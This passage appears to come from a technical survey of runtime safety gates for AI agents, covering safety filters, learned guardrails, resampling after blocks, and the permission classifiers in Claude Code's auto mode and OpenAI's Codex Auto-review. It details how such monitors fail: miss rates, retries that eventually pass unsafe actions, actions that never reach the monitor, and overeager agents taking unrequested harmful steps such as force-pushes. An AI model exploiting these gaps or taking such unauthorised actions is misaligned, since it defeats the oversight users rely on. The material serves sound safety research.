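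How long the trusted model stays in control also matters. Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if the backup keeps control until some release condition holds. The F-16's system is latched because it continues the recovery until the aircraft is clear of the ground. In defer-to-trusted as described here, the untrusted policy regains control after one action, but a rollback may take several calls, and the untrusted policy's next call could interfere with it. An exact filter can return control immediately because it checks, for every new action, that recovery would still be possible afterward.

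Run-time assurance can also use an unverified backup controller. The backup proposes a recovery, and the monitor checks by simulation that it works before approving the primary controller's action. If the backup later fails to find a new recovery, the system follows the last one that passed the check. A gate could use a trusted model in the same way. Before the agent switches the website, the trusted model would write a rollback plan, and the gate would test it on copies of both databases and save it. If the gate later raised a flag, it would use the tested plan instead of a new, untested one from the trusted model.

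The plan is only as reliable as its test, and some steps can't be tested in advance. A company can try database changes on a copy, but it has no similar way to find out whether a supplier would return a mistaken payment. Writing and testing a plan before every call would also take a lot of time and computation, so a gate might do this only for calls after which stopping would no longer be safe.

### Training the monitor and fallback together

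If a designer can't write a recovery plan by hand, a guardrail can learn one from experience in a simulator. Pandya and colleagues trained such a guardrail for language-model agents, using a Llama model with one billion parameters. In their main test, the model read a text description of a road with two obstacles and chose whether to steer left, right or straight ahead. The car moved at a constant speed, so it couldn't brake.

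After each move, the simulator calculated the car's distance from the nearest obstacle or road edge. Missing the goal also counted as a failure. From many simulated drives, the guardrail learned to estimate the safety value of each steering choice. The monitor checks the sign of this value, and the fallback is the choice with the highest value, as in the exact filter's switching rule.

The researchers first let each guard steer at every step, which tests the fallback alone.

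| Guard | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on outcomes, with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained to copy that guard's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| Trained on outcomes, reading only text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's judgement of each move | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

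The text-based guardrail performed nearly as well as the guard that was given the true state. That guard also failed on 13.2 per cent of the drives, though some of those may have started where no steering could have prevented a crash. The general-purpose models did much worse, but they date from 2024 and 2025 and had little or no time to reason, so the result is weak evidence of how newer models would do.

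The researchers then used the guardrail as a filter for three Llama models of different sizes, without retraining it for each. It gave the highest success rate with all three. They also trained a monitor that predicted only whether the next move would cause a failure, and stopped the simulation whenever it flagged one. This monitor had the lowest failure rate because a drive that ended before the crash did not count as a failure, but its success rate was no higher than with no guard. A real car would have kept moving, so a test that counts every refusal as safe can favour a guard that prevents no accidents.

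Pandya and colleagues also gave the next-step monitor a good recovery policy. They used the guard trained to copy the best one, which had reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of drives when it steered throughout. The success rate still did not improve substantially. The prompt describes a car that covers 5 metres between decisions and has a turning radius of 12 metres, so by the time the next move would cause a crash, steering may not be able to prevent it. Defer-to-trusted can fail in the same way when the monitor judges only the current action, because even a capable, trusted model may take over too late.

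The outcome-trained guardrail had a related weakness. It approved 44 per cent of the moves after which its own fallback failed (a true-negative rate of 0.56). Its estimates of which states were safe agreed closely with those of the guard that had the true state, but its fallback drove worse, so it overestimated its ability to recover. By the safety filter theorem, this monitor isn't valid, because it approves actions that its fallback can't recover from. Requiring a higher value before approving a move would make it more cautious, but it would also intervene more often. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, though they suggest that conformal methods could provide one after training.

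A fallback that relies on a person to act can fail even when its advice is correct. In another driving test, the guardrail could only advise a simulated human driver, played by a second language model. The researchers gave the guardrail the correct steering choice, and it had to write a sentence to persuade the driver. When it stepped in only at moments its monitor judged dangerous, the driver's failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. With a driver that heeded only urgent-sounding advice, the rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent.

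The shopping cart test is weaker evidence because it used only eight starting carts. The guardrail succeeded with seven, as did GPT-4o without special training. The untrained model the guardrail was built from succeeded with five, or 62.5 per cent. The difference between the guardrail and the untrained model could easily be luck, because a policy with a long-run success rate of 62.5 per cent would succeed with at least seven out of eight random carts about 14 per cent of the time.

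All of these results come from simulators, which the method also needs for training. Pandya and colleagues say that finding simulators with reliable safety outcomes is still an open challenge for many kinds of agent. Their guardrail also learns one fixed definition of failure, and they leave it to future work to let users change that definition after training. The simulated car's state consists of only a position and a heading, but training its guardrail took 66 hours on one GPU. A guardrail for database migrations would need a simulator that reproduces how a company's programs depend on its data, including undocumented dependencies.

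## Asking the policy for another proposal

Suppose an assistant proposes to pay an invoice into an account that the monitor flags as suspicious. The gate can block the payment and ask the assistant for another proposal. This is called resampling, and it needs no trusted model, recovery plan or reviewer. It works well for simple slips, since an assistant that miscopied an account number may well copy it correctly the second time. But the new proposal comes from the same policy, so the result depends on how often that policy proposes something unsafe.

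### What passes if the gate keeps asking

Resampling is a form of rejection sampling, a standard statistical method. The gate draws a proposal, tests it, and draws again if the monitor flags it. Assume for now that the draws are independent and that refusals don't affect them. A draw is unsafe and passes with probability $q\beta$, and it is safe and passes with probability $(1-q)(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the false-block and miss rates. The gate carries out the first proposal that passes, so the share of unsafe actions among those carried out is

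$$\frac{q\beta}{q\beta+(1-q)(1-\alpha)}.$$

The average number of draws is 1 divided by the denominator. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive the equivalent formulas for a language model that keeps answering a question until a checker accepts an answer. With a false-block rate of 5 per cent and a miss rate of 10 per cent, the formulas give these results:

| Unsafe share of proposals | Unsafe share of actions carried out | Average draws |
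|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 49% | 5.4 |
| 100% | 100% | 10 |

Passing the test divides the odds that an action is unsafe by $(1-\alpha)/\beta$, which is 9.5 here. Starting odds of 1 to 99 become negligible, but starting odds of 9 to 1 only fall to roughly even.

A gate that does nothing after refusing a flagged proposal carries out fewer actions than one that asks for another proposal, but the ratio of unsafe to safe actions is the same. When 90 per cent of proposals are unsafe, the gate that does nothing carries out an unsafe action 9 per cent of the time and a safe one 9.5 per cent of the time. Asking until a proposal passes raises these figures to 49 and 51 per cent. When only 1 per cent of proposals are unsafe, asking again adds almost no risk and recovers nearly all the safe actions that the monitor would have stopped.

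Under these assumptions, a false block only leads to another draw, so the designer can set a stricter threshold. With a false-block rate of 10 per cent and a miss rate of 1 per cent, the policy that is unsafe 90 per cent of the time gets an unsafe action through 9 per cent of the time and needs about ten draws on average. Dorner and colleagues prove that stricter thresholds keep improving the result if the monitor's trade-off curve has the usual bowed shape. They also prove that tests with lenient thresholds can't generally predict the result with strict ones, because two checkers that perform identically when they accept most answers can perform very differently when they accept few.

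### Repeated tries and caps

If every proposal is unsafe, uncapped resampling eventually carries one out, however small the miss rate, unless it is zero. With a cap of $K$ independent tries, the probability is

$$1-(1-\beta)^K.$$

If a monitor misses 10 per cent of unsafe actions, the chance that it lets at least one through rises from 10 per cent with one unsafe proposal to 41 per cent with five independent ones.

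Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for capped draws from which one can calculate the results for a policy that sometimes proposes safe actions. If $s$ is the probability that a draw passes, some draw passes with probability $1-(1-s)^K$, and the unsafe share of what passes doesn't depend on $K$. With the same monitor as before:

| Cap on tries | Unsafe action, 90% of proposals unsafe | Safe action, 90% of proposals unsafe | Unsafe action, all proposals unsafe |
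|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| 5 | 31% | 33% | 41% |
| None | 49% | 51% | 100% |

In the remaining cases, the tries run out and the gate carries out no action. The cap on tries therefore limits how often the agent acts, but it doesn't make the accepted actions any safer.

Retries also make calibration harder. An episode of 20 actions with up to five tries each can contain 100 proposals, and a miss on any of them can cause harm. To keep the risk for the episode below 5 per cent, conformal calibration must use a target miss rate of 0.05 per cent per proposal. This requires at least 1,999 unsafe examples, compared with 399 without retries. The examples also have to represent what the policy proposes after a refusal, which may differ from its first attempts.

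*OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, allows at most three proposals in any one state. The effect of such a cap depends on what happens after the last try. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guardrail then blocks the call permanently and alerts a human. But in *Think Before You Act* (2026), a gate on changes to records allows two revisions and then carries out the next proposal without checking it.

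That last rule prevents a mistaken gate from blocking an agent indefinitely. After the second flag, the gate also sends the agent an instruction to reply to the user and not call the tool again, and an agent that follows it does no harm. But the gate does not protect against a policy that proposes only unsafe actions. If 90 per cent of proposals are unsafe and refusals don't change that rate, two checked tries followed by an unchecked one still produce an unsafe action 76 per cent of the time.

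### When the errors are related

The 41 per cent figure assumes that the monitor's errors on the five tries are independent. Correlated errors change the result, as they do for misses over an episode. The figure falls to 10 per cent if the monitor always judges all five tries alike, and rises to 50 per cent if it never misses more than one.

A policy's own mistakes are often correlated too, because it gets stuck on particular tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved problems from a mathematics benchmark on an average of 27 per cent of attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96 per cent of them within ten attempts each. Iyengar found that it solved 61 per cent, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

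For this reason, even a flag should change what the designer expects from the next proposal. Suppose that on nine tasks out of ten, 1 per cent of proposals are unsafe, and on the tenth, 90 per cent are. Before any test, a proposal has about a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. After one flag from the monitor in the first table, the task is more likely to be one where most proposals are unsafe, and the next proposal has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe. Of the actions that pass on the first try, 1.1 per cent are unsafe, compared with 30 per cent of those that pass only on a later try.

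Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan observed this effect in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had language models write programs until one passed a short set of tests, then checked it with a much longer set. As they allowed more attempts, a larger share of the programs that passed were wrong, because the models solved the easy tasks early and were left with the hard ones. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all.

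The models in that study are now old, but with any model, more attempts can't make a passing program on a given task more likely to be correct. Stronger models propose fewer wrong programs, though their wrong programs may be harder to detect. In Iyengar's later analysis of 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed the short tests rose from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o.

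So a better model can raise the miss rate while lowering the overall risk. Assuming every correct program passes, about 12 per cent of accepted programs are wrong when the model is wrong nine times in ten and 1.5 per cent of its wrong programs pass. The figure falls to about 3 per cent when the model is wrong once in ten and 31 per cent of its wrong programs pass. Iyengar concludes that developers need to measure the checker again whenever they change the model. For checkers that give scores, setting a new threshold for each model removed the effect in one comparison of two Llama models.

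False blocks can also repeat, and resampling doesn't help if the monitor rejects every correct way of doing a task. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which people put pressure on agents in conversation, one guard blocked 32.2 per cent of the calls it checked. In 101 harmless episodes, it never approved an authorised call, and 100 of those episodes failed as a result.

### Taking the least suspicious of several draws

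A gate can also draw several proposals at once and carry out the one with the lowest suspicion score. If 90 per cent of proposals are unsafe and the gate draws five, all five are unsafe 59 per cent of the time, and even a perfect ranking then selects an unsafe action. If every proposal is unsafe, this gate always carries out an unsafe action unless it also has a threshold. With a threshold, the least suspicious draw passes exactly when at least one of the five would have passed, so the probability that it passes is again 41 per cent.

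Dorner and colleagues compare best-of-N, which takes the top-scoring of N proposals, with drawing proposals until one passes. Both approach the same accuracy as the number of draws grows, but drawing until one passes is more accurate for the same average computation. Best-of-N also depends on how reliable the highest scores are. In one of Iyengar's comparisons, choosing the answer with the best combined score was 86 to 93 per cent accurate on a mathematics benchmark, against about 81 per cent when language-model judges accepted or rejected answers. On a set of science questions, choosing by combined score was only about 43 per cent accurate, against 46 to 49 per cent for a single judge's verdict.

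### Why a fresh draw has no certificate

When a safety filter rejects a proposal, it already has a safe replacement, because its monitor checked the fallback before approving the previous action. A resampling gate has no checked fallback, so the next proposal may also be unsafe, and there may be no safe action left to propose. For example, once the agent with the shopping cart has used its five removals, no further proposal can bring the total under budget.

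Ray calls a substitute prefix-safe if adding it to any run that has obeyed the rule so far leaves a run that still obeys it. A designer can establish this before deploying the gate. A new proposal from the policy, by contrast, has only passed the monitor's test. If that test sometimes errs, the probability that the action is safe depends on $q$, which describes the policy the gate is supposed to guard against.

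With an exact monitor ($\beta=0$), the probability that an unsafe action passes is zero after any number of tries. The guarantee still requires that waiting for an acceptable proposal is safe, as it is with the daily cap on transfers but not halfway through the database migration.

A gate can resample the policy up to a fixed number of times and then switch to a certified fallback if no proposal passes. The safety filter theorem covers this design if the monitor is valid and the recovery remains available throughout the waiting time. The extra draws then give the policy more chances to do useful work, and safety doesn't depend on any of them succeeding.

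### How a block changes the next proposal

An agent is usually told that its action was refused, so its next proposal isn't an independent draw. It may correct the mistake, repeat the call, give up or try something else. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents guardrails verified in Lean, counted how often agents repeated blocked calls. Without an explanation, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 tries per action. With an explanation, it made about 1.4 tries per action.

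Agents also recovered from a larger share of denied actions when they were given explanations, but the increase was only from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent across all the models. They recovered more often when they could supply what was missing, for example by looking up a customer or asking for confirmation.

What happens after a block also depends on whether the blocked proposal was authorised. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examined this for one defence. After the defence blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, the agent went on to achieve what the user had authorised in 12 cases. After it blocked nine authorised proposals, the agent failed to do so in all nine. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a block can return a misdirected agent to the user's task and can also prevent an agent that was acting correctly from completing it.

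Error rates measured on recorded proposals can't show such effects. Ray proves this with two simple systems that each make two proposals. The monitor gives every proposal the same score, so its scores don't distinguish safe proposals from unsafe ones. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is always safe in both systems. Records collected without a gate therefore look identical for both systems. If the gate blocks the first proposal, the second is safe in system A but may be unsafe in system B.

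To rule out all risk, the gate has to block the first proposal in both systems. It can then allow the second in A but not in B. Suppose the first proposal is unsafe 10 per cent of the time, and B's second proposal is unsafe half the time after a block. The gate then blocks an average of 0.9 safe proposals per episode in A and 1.4 in B. The designer cannot determine from scores and ungated records which system is behind the gate.

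Another of Ray's models shows why a gate should keep a record of what it has blocked. The first proposal gets a high score in 40 per cent of episodes. It is unsafe 80 per cent of the time when its score is high and 20 per cent of the time when its score is low. Allowing a proposal ends the episode, while blocking the first leads to a second, which always gets a low score. The second proposal is unsafe 60 per cent of the time if the first scored high, but 2 per cent of the time if the first scored low.

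Without a gate, 44 per cent of episodes in this model end unsafely. Blocking only proposals with high scores reduces this to 36 per cent, because the replacement proposals are often unsafe too. To reduce it to 5 per cent, a gate that stores the first score has to block an average of 0.55 safe proposals per episode. A gate that uses only the current score and step has to block 0.86, and a gate with one fixed threshold has to block 1.14.

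### The same tasks with and without a gate

Ray also ran a real agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, on AgentDojo's tasks and planted attacks, with and without gates. The judges were models of the same size or smaller, each with its own threshold. The gate dropped any call that scored at or above the threshold, and the agent then continued. Each condition had 949 episodes.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Episodes with a successful attack | Tasks completed |
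|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but task success fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. Much of that loss brought no safety benefit. In the 560 episodes set in one simulated workspace, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate blocked 85 per cent of calls and reduced task success from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. The lighter gate reduced task success only slightly, but its effect on attacks could have been due to chance.

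A judge's results on recorded items did not predict these outcomes well. Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in Ray's tests of calibration, did not significantly reduce attacks at any of three thresholds on two groups of tasks. On the banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35 per cent of calls but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

To see which episodes changed, Ray ran another 389 episodes with each gate and without one, pairing them by task and planted goal. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Those 5 were more than half of the 9 attacks that succeeded with the gate. With the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22, so it appeared to cause almost as many successful attacks as it prevented.

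Ray's explanation is that blocking one call changed what the agent did next, which sometimes led to an attack. Some of the differences may also be random, because the agent's behavior varied between runs even at the most deterministic setting. The stricter gate's net benefit is far too large for this variation to easily explain, but the evidence that the gate caused any particular attack is weaker.

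Developers can sometimes measure these effects without rerunning everything. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes gates that end an episode at the first flag from gates that let the agent retry. Records of ungated runs can show what a stopping gate would have prevented, if they include when any harm occurred, but not what an agent would do after a refusal it never received. In an experiment with agents that ran commands in an isolated environment, 7,200 recorded episodes weren't enough to decide whether either of two retry gates was acceptable.

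The researchers then restored the environment to the point where each gate would first have blocked a call, and ran only what followed. These partial reruns led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent. The method depends on the restored environment matching the original and on the agent not anticipating the gate. When the researchers told the agent about a gate in its instructions, the prediction for the live runs was wrong.

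## Permission gates: people and classifiers that approve actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules decide many of the agent's tool calls, a classifier reviews most of the rest, and a person takes over if the classifier keeps refusing calls. In current versions, auto mode is the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

### The order of decisions

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, sets out a fixed order in which the first matching step decides. Leaving aside a few exceptions, the steps are these:

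1. The software compares the call with the rules in the user's or organisation's settings. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule lets it through.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, go ahead without review.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and network requests.
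4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives a reason and can try something else.

Some users have allow rules so broad that they would bypass the third step. For example, a rule that approves every command starting with "python" approves any Python program. While auto mode is on, it suspends these broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. It compares the pending call with a list of blocked categories written in ordinary language. Most are soft, so the user can clear the block by describing the exact action. For example, asking the agent to clean up a repository does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the repository's shared history, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. The user cannot clear a hard block this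 way. The built-in hard category covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve it. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Exact rules and statistical judgments

| Part of the gate | What decides | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Deny, ask and allow rules | The text of the call | Exact |
| Free passage for reading and project edits | The type of call and the file's location | Exact |
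| Soft and hard categories | The classifier's interpretation | Statistical |
| Block when the classifier gives no usable verdict | Whether a verdict arrived | Exact |
| Return to manual approval | A count of the classifier's blocks | Exact count of statistical verdicts |
| Approval at a prompt | A person's attention and knowledge | Statistical |

A hard category takes effect only if the classifier recognises that an action belongs to it. In March 2026, before Anthropic announced the hard categories, the classifier missed 5.7 per cent of synthetic attempts to send data out. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in an organisation's centrally managed settings. The software applies this rule before the classifier, and individual users cannot override it.

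A boundary that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", gives less protection because the classifier looks for it in the transcript at every check, and the software may remove it when shortening a long conversation.

Deny rules match the text of a call rather than its effect, so they may miss the same operation written in another form. Many of the rules that developers care about also can't be stated exactly. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) compared the security rules in 481 public instruction files for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. Only about 4 to 16 per cent of the rules had a matching control, depending on how closely the control had to fit. A deny rule can enforce "Never run npm publish", which forbids one command, but not a ban on putting customer secrets in logs, because something has to judge what counts as a secret.

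Yan's search method found about two thirds of the security rules in a sample of complete files, so the share among all rules could differ somewhat. The classifier also reads these instruction files, so in auto mode a rule without a matching control can still influence the verdict, though this is not guaranteed.

Claude Code blocks an action if the classifier returns no usable verdict. The gate applies this rule exactly, which limits the damage when the classifier fails. The airline gates in Reddy and colleagues' experiment instead let calls through when their code crashed.

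### Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session

After three consecutive blocks, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Users cannot change these limits. If the user approves the action at the prompt, auto mode resumes. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to answer the prompt. In the design Anthropic described in March, the process ended in that case, but according to the current documentation, the agent continues without the blocked action.

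An agent that proposes only safe actions should rarely reach either limit by chance. If errors were independent and occurred at the 0.4 per cent false-block rate that Anthropic measured in March, twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 reviewed calls on average, and the chance that three given calls would all be falsely blocked would be about 1 in 16 million. In practice the errors are often related. Anthropic's documentation lists missing information about a company's own systems as the usual reason for repeated blocks, so the classifier may keep refusing the same legitimate destination.

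Limiting resampling does little to lower the risk from an agent that proposes only unsafe actions. If the gate misses 17 per cent of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, the formula for capped resampling gives a 43 per cent chance that it approves at least one of the first three proposals.

When the agent does reach the limit, the gate's safety depends on the person who answers the prompt.

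### Approval fatigue and the 1,053 testers

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. The high rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most prompts concern safe actions that a careful reviewer would also approve. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. But users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, not because they think it is dangerous.

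The settings files are better evidence that people want fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all checks. OpenAI similarly found that a sizable minority of its own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python".

Anthropic commissioned an experiment to measure attention directly and published the results in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran even when approved.

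The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. From the overlaps that Anthropic reports, one can work out the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5 per cent of those it allowed, so the testers' errors tended to coincide with the classifier's.

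Early in a session, testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5 per cent, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue would explain this decline. Unless the experimenters chose at random when the dangerous command appeared, differences between testers would also explain it, because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so account for more of the later results.

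The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large to be due to chance, and the comparison is fair in that both sides judged the same commands. The result shows that people in this setting seldom notice a dangerous command among routine ones. It is weaker evidence about developers at work. The testers had none of their own code at stake, which may have made them less careful, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Someone who reviews a few changes to a production system is also in a different position from someone who has already clicked through 50 prompts. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes production changes.

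The experiment also measured only misses. The false-block rate of 0.4 per cent from March comes from other data and an earlier version of the gate. Clearly dangerous commands may be easier to classify than an overeager agent's actions, which often look like reasonable steps towards the user's goal.

People may pay more attention to a prompt that follows several blocked actions, since it is rare and comes with a warning. Auto mode's return to manual approval depends on this extra attention, but neither the approval statistics nor the experiment measured it.

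### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. From May to June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had consented to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. At severity 7 or above, 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

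These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, of which 10 did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including every harmful one, the shares would be 6.3 per cent for manual mode and 2.4 per cent for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if the systems also flagged sessions in which the classifier had blocked a dangerous attempt. Anthropic published the percentages without the number of sessions, so readers cannot check how often each mode led to a flag.

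The users had also chosen their mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each call himself when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more opportunities to do harm. Without random assignment, we cannot tell how much of the gap is due to the classifier.

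The comparison is useful mainly because it concerns real work, unlike the tester study. Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product, commissioned the tester study, and paid outside firms for adversarial tests. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, has asked for more independent confirmation of one of the results.

### What the published error rates measure

Anthropic measured its March 2026 false-block rate of 0.4 per cent on tool calls from its own employees. It measured the miss rate of 17 per cent on 52 unsafe examples from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. These examples exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be better or worse at catching.

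In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to the code), the classifier treated the request as permission to force-push. Anthropic's engineers tried changing the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They consider auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all permission prompts, but arguably a step back for people who carefully review every action.

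In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed 81 per cent of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation.

The number of blocks in ordinary use is weak evidence of either error rate. Gusto found at least one denial in about 10 per cent of its session transcripts, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a classifier that wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of safe calls would also produce a denial in about 10 per cent of sessions with 26 safe calls. Gusto would have to look at what the classifier blocked to find out which explanation is right.

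### Judging a command by its effects

Classifiers make some errors because they lack information. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to remove temporary build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the standard command for this. In one project the command deletes only the build files, but in another, a project file defines the same command to delete the source code as well. A monitor that reads only the conversation and the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

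Caper is a gate that runs each command in an isolated container, which it can restore to its previous state. It records which files the command changed, which protected data it read and whether it tried to reach the network. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper undoes them and gives the agent a reason. Like Tether, the information-flow gate described earlier, Caper can hold actions back because they take place on a system it controls. Caper cannot recall data that has left the container, so its developers disabled network access.

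They tested it on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool did unrequested damage. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| Gate inside Claude Code | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's classifier | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.9% | 2.0% |

The agent and the approving model were the same in both rows, so most of the difference comes from observing the effects. The approving model was from OpenAI, not the one Anthropic uses, so the first row reflects auto mode's design more than the product customers run. Wu and colleagues also built this benchmark to contain harm that a command's text does not reveal. On a more varied set of 682 tasks from another benchmark, the gap was smaller, at 14.8 against 10.0 per cent.

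Stricter judgment did not make up for the missing information. Without the report, the approving model in the researchers' own test program let 17.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless versions. With the report, those rates fell to 7.8 and 1.0 per cent. Auto mode supplies a little information of this kind. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the classifier.

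### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, runs in a sandbox that limits what it can affect. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces this sandbox, which is typically the current project folder, and network access is off by default. Codex can act freely inside the sandbox but has to request permission to act outside it. A person used to answer these requests. In the newer arrangement, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a second agent answers them instead.

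*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
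|---|---|---|
| What goes to review | Most calls other than reading and project edits, unless a rule decides first | Requests to act outside the sandbox |
| What the reviewer reads | User messages and tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| What follows | Manual approval | The agent's current turn ends |
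| Misses on overeager actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Safe actions blocked | 0.4% of all calls tested | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

The error rates in the last two rows come from different test sets, so they can't be used to judge which reviewer is better. OpenAI also treated users' approvals as correct when calculating its false-block figure. If tired users approved some dangerous requests, a reviewer's correct refusals of those requests would count as false blocks.

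Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot influence the verdict, but this also removes information about where a value came from. OpenAI's reviewer uses tool results as evidence, which exposes it to whatever the agent has read. It can also look up missing facts itself, although it seldom does.

Codex's exact part, the sandbox, is stronger than a list of deny rules because the operating system blocks a forbidden effect however the agent words the command. Its statistical part, Auto-review, is no more certain than Anthropic's, and OpenAI states that it is "not a deterministic security guarantee". Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode.

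### Actions that never reach the monitor

A monitor cannot block an action that takes effect without passing through it. Let $c$ be the share of unsafe actions that the gate sends to its monitor and $\beta$ the monitor's miss rate on those. If nothing else stops the remainder, the share of all unsafe actions that take effect is

$$(1-c)+c\beta.$$

With $c$ at 80 per cent and $\beta$ at 17 per cent, about 34 per cent of unsafe actions take effect. A perfect monitor would reduce this only to 20 per cent. A published miss rate therefore describes the whole gate only if every unsafe action reaches the monitor.

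Both products deliberately leave some actions unreviewed to save time and avoid needless blocks. Anthropic exempts edits to project files because developers can inspect them later through version control. Developers can also use it to restore earlier saved versions, but not work that was never saved there. OpenAI relies on the sandbox to contain actions the reviewer does not see. Data cannot leave the sandbox while the network is off, but an agent can still ruin the files inside. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the damage in their tasks happens inside the project folder, where the reviewer would not see it.

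Users can widen or narrow the range of actions that get reviewed. In Claude Code, even a narrow allow rule can let through a destructive option that the rule's author did not foresee. One setting suspends all allow rules for shell commands, which sends nearly every such command to the classifier and adds a delay each time. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox in small steps, and warns that broad rules often remove the boundary the reviewer is meant to guard.

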